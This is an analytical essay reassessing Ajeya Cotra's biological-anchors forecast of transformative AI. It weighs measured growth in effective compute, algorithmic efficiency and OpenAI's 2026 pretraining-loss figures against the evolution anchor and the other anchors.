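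In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander regards the continuation of Moore's law as one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. He thinks the model is still useful for calculating a date for AGI given those assumptions. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't have mattered much.

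How much Moore's law matters depends on the anchor. In 2025, Cotra's assumed budget of $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, 14.4 orders of magnitude short of the 10^41 FLOP that the evolution anchor requires. Her model closes that gap in the late 2070s, with 6.4 orders from cheaper computation, 3 from larger budgets and 5 from better algorithms. Cheaper computation contributes the most, and prices have to keep falling for more than fifty years. Nostalgebraist was therefore largely right about the evolution anchor. Alexander's answer works for the lower anchors, which need much less from hardware and determine most of the forecast for the next few decades.

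Alexander's review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41, as does his own earlier account, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In that account he wondered what the number could be good for "except as an extreme upper bound", since human intelligence surely did not require the evolution of Australia's marsupials. He also changed the weights, slowed the fall in prices, sped up algorithmic progress and cut the largest budget to a tenth, which moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. The evolution anchor still implied that there would probably be no AI this century.

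### The error in the 2020 forecast

Alexander's review takes most of its numbers from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's work to include AI systems that speed up AI research. Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements of effective compute, which is the computation used for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold.

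| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The expected growth in computation is the expected total divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Part of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither model included. After six years at these rates, effective compute would be almost 700 times larger than expected. With the measured rates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030, compared with his original median of 2043.

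Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because AlexNet's task was narrow and had a clear score that many researchers could work to improve. Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones.

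A single multiplier may also not be able to describe algorithmic progress, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a network design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, some of the threefold annual gain exists only because companies keep training larger models. Davidson guesses that companies re-measure their progress every few months. If so, the distortion is small for his question, which is whether better software alone could cause an explosion in AI abilities.

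Yudkowsky objected that, by his calculation, Cotra's rate implied a computer could play professional-level Go with only 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, which he found absurd. At a threefold improvement a year, a ten-year difference corresponds to 59,000 times as much computation, which makes the claim less absurd. But if the newer methods are better mainly because they keep improving with scale, even that much computation might not be enough for the old ones.

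Faster algorithmic progress doesn't bring the evolution anchor closer, because Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms to five orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would reach that limit in ten and a half years instead of 33, but hardware and budgets still wouldn't meet the reduced requirement until the late 2070s. Removing the limit wouldn't be justified, because a program that copies natural selection couldn't use most of these gains.

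### The 2026 record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of a text, and their loss is the average error of those predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from pretraining and that companies should compare their models by loss. OpenAI tested its models on its own code and reported their loss as log-perplexity, another name for it.

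According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to a choice among 2.5. A model that scored about 0.76, equivalent to 2.1 options, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

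Cotra now works at the evaluation group METR, where she helped to analyse the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

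The new rate might not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up. The measurements are also imperfect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

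Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes models useful. The published scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, and points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when companies began to use more reinforcement learning and let models work for longer on each answer. This happened before loss began to fall faster.

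Yudkowsky's suspicion that GPT-style networks would level off therefore looked partly right for about three years, if one considers only OpenAI's pretraining. It looks wrong now, although today's models also differ from the exact design he had in mind. When OpenAI published its figures, he made the more general point that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Biological anchors attempt that kind of prediction by using brains and evolution to guess how much training a given level of ability requires. OpenAI's record does not support the idea that anyone can do this in advance.

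### Fourteen orders of magnitude below the anchor

GPT-6 Astra's training run used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, fourteen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Models of its generation have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They don't meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI, because they have not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they do a good deal of the intellectual work she was trying to forecast.

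Her anchors are in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust for newer models' better algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of about 700 in six years, which makes GPT-6 Astra's training run equivalent to 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. That is well above the median of the lifetime anchor, about two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon network anchor, and eleven orders below the evolution anchor.

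This is consistent with evolution as a ceiling, since a ceiling should be higher than the real requirement. It counts heavily against the separate hypothesis that people will need about 10^41 FLOP. Suppose a forecaster gives that hypothesis a 10% probability, as Cotra did, and thinks abilities like these would be twenty times less likely at this scale if it were true. The probability then falls to about half a percent. It shouldn't fall to zero, because language models have learned mostly from what people write down. People write a great deal about mathematics but very little about how to keep their balance or follow a moving object, skills animals had long before anyone could write. Some of the remaining abilities may be much harder to learn from text.

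The success of these models is much weaker evidence of how much computation a rerun of evolution would take, because they learned from text written by people who already had human brains and thousands of years of culture. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this head start. Epoch AI puts the number of people who have ever lived at about 100 billion. If each brain performed 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years, together they performed about 10^35 FLOP, which is a hundred million times the computation in GPT-6 Astra's training run but a millionth of the evolution anchor. Very few of those people's thoughts ended up in the training data, but the ones that did were often the best results of long searches, such as proofs and working programs.

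Growing up takes a child only about 10^24 FLOP of brain activity, less than a nine-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. But the child inherits a brain design that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and learns from the same culture that produced the model's training text. Neither figure therefore measures the computation needed to produce intelligence from nothing.

One objection is that text only provides examples, and gradient descent finds the methods of reasoning by itself. Reinforcement learning partly supports this, because models improve by trying many solutions and keeping what works, which is closer to natural selection than to copying, and some of their proofs contain ideas that no person had written down. But these models have already learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins. A good test would be to train networks of the same size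 in a world without any human products and see whether they learn to reason. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned board games this way, starting from random play with only the rules, but nobody has done the same for general intelligence.

We can't tell from today's AI whether the evolution of intelligence was easy or extraordinarily lucky. If our ancestors got through a very hard step, everything people have written came after it, so a model that learns from that writing never has to take the step itself.
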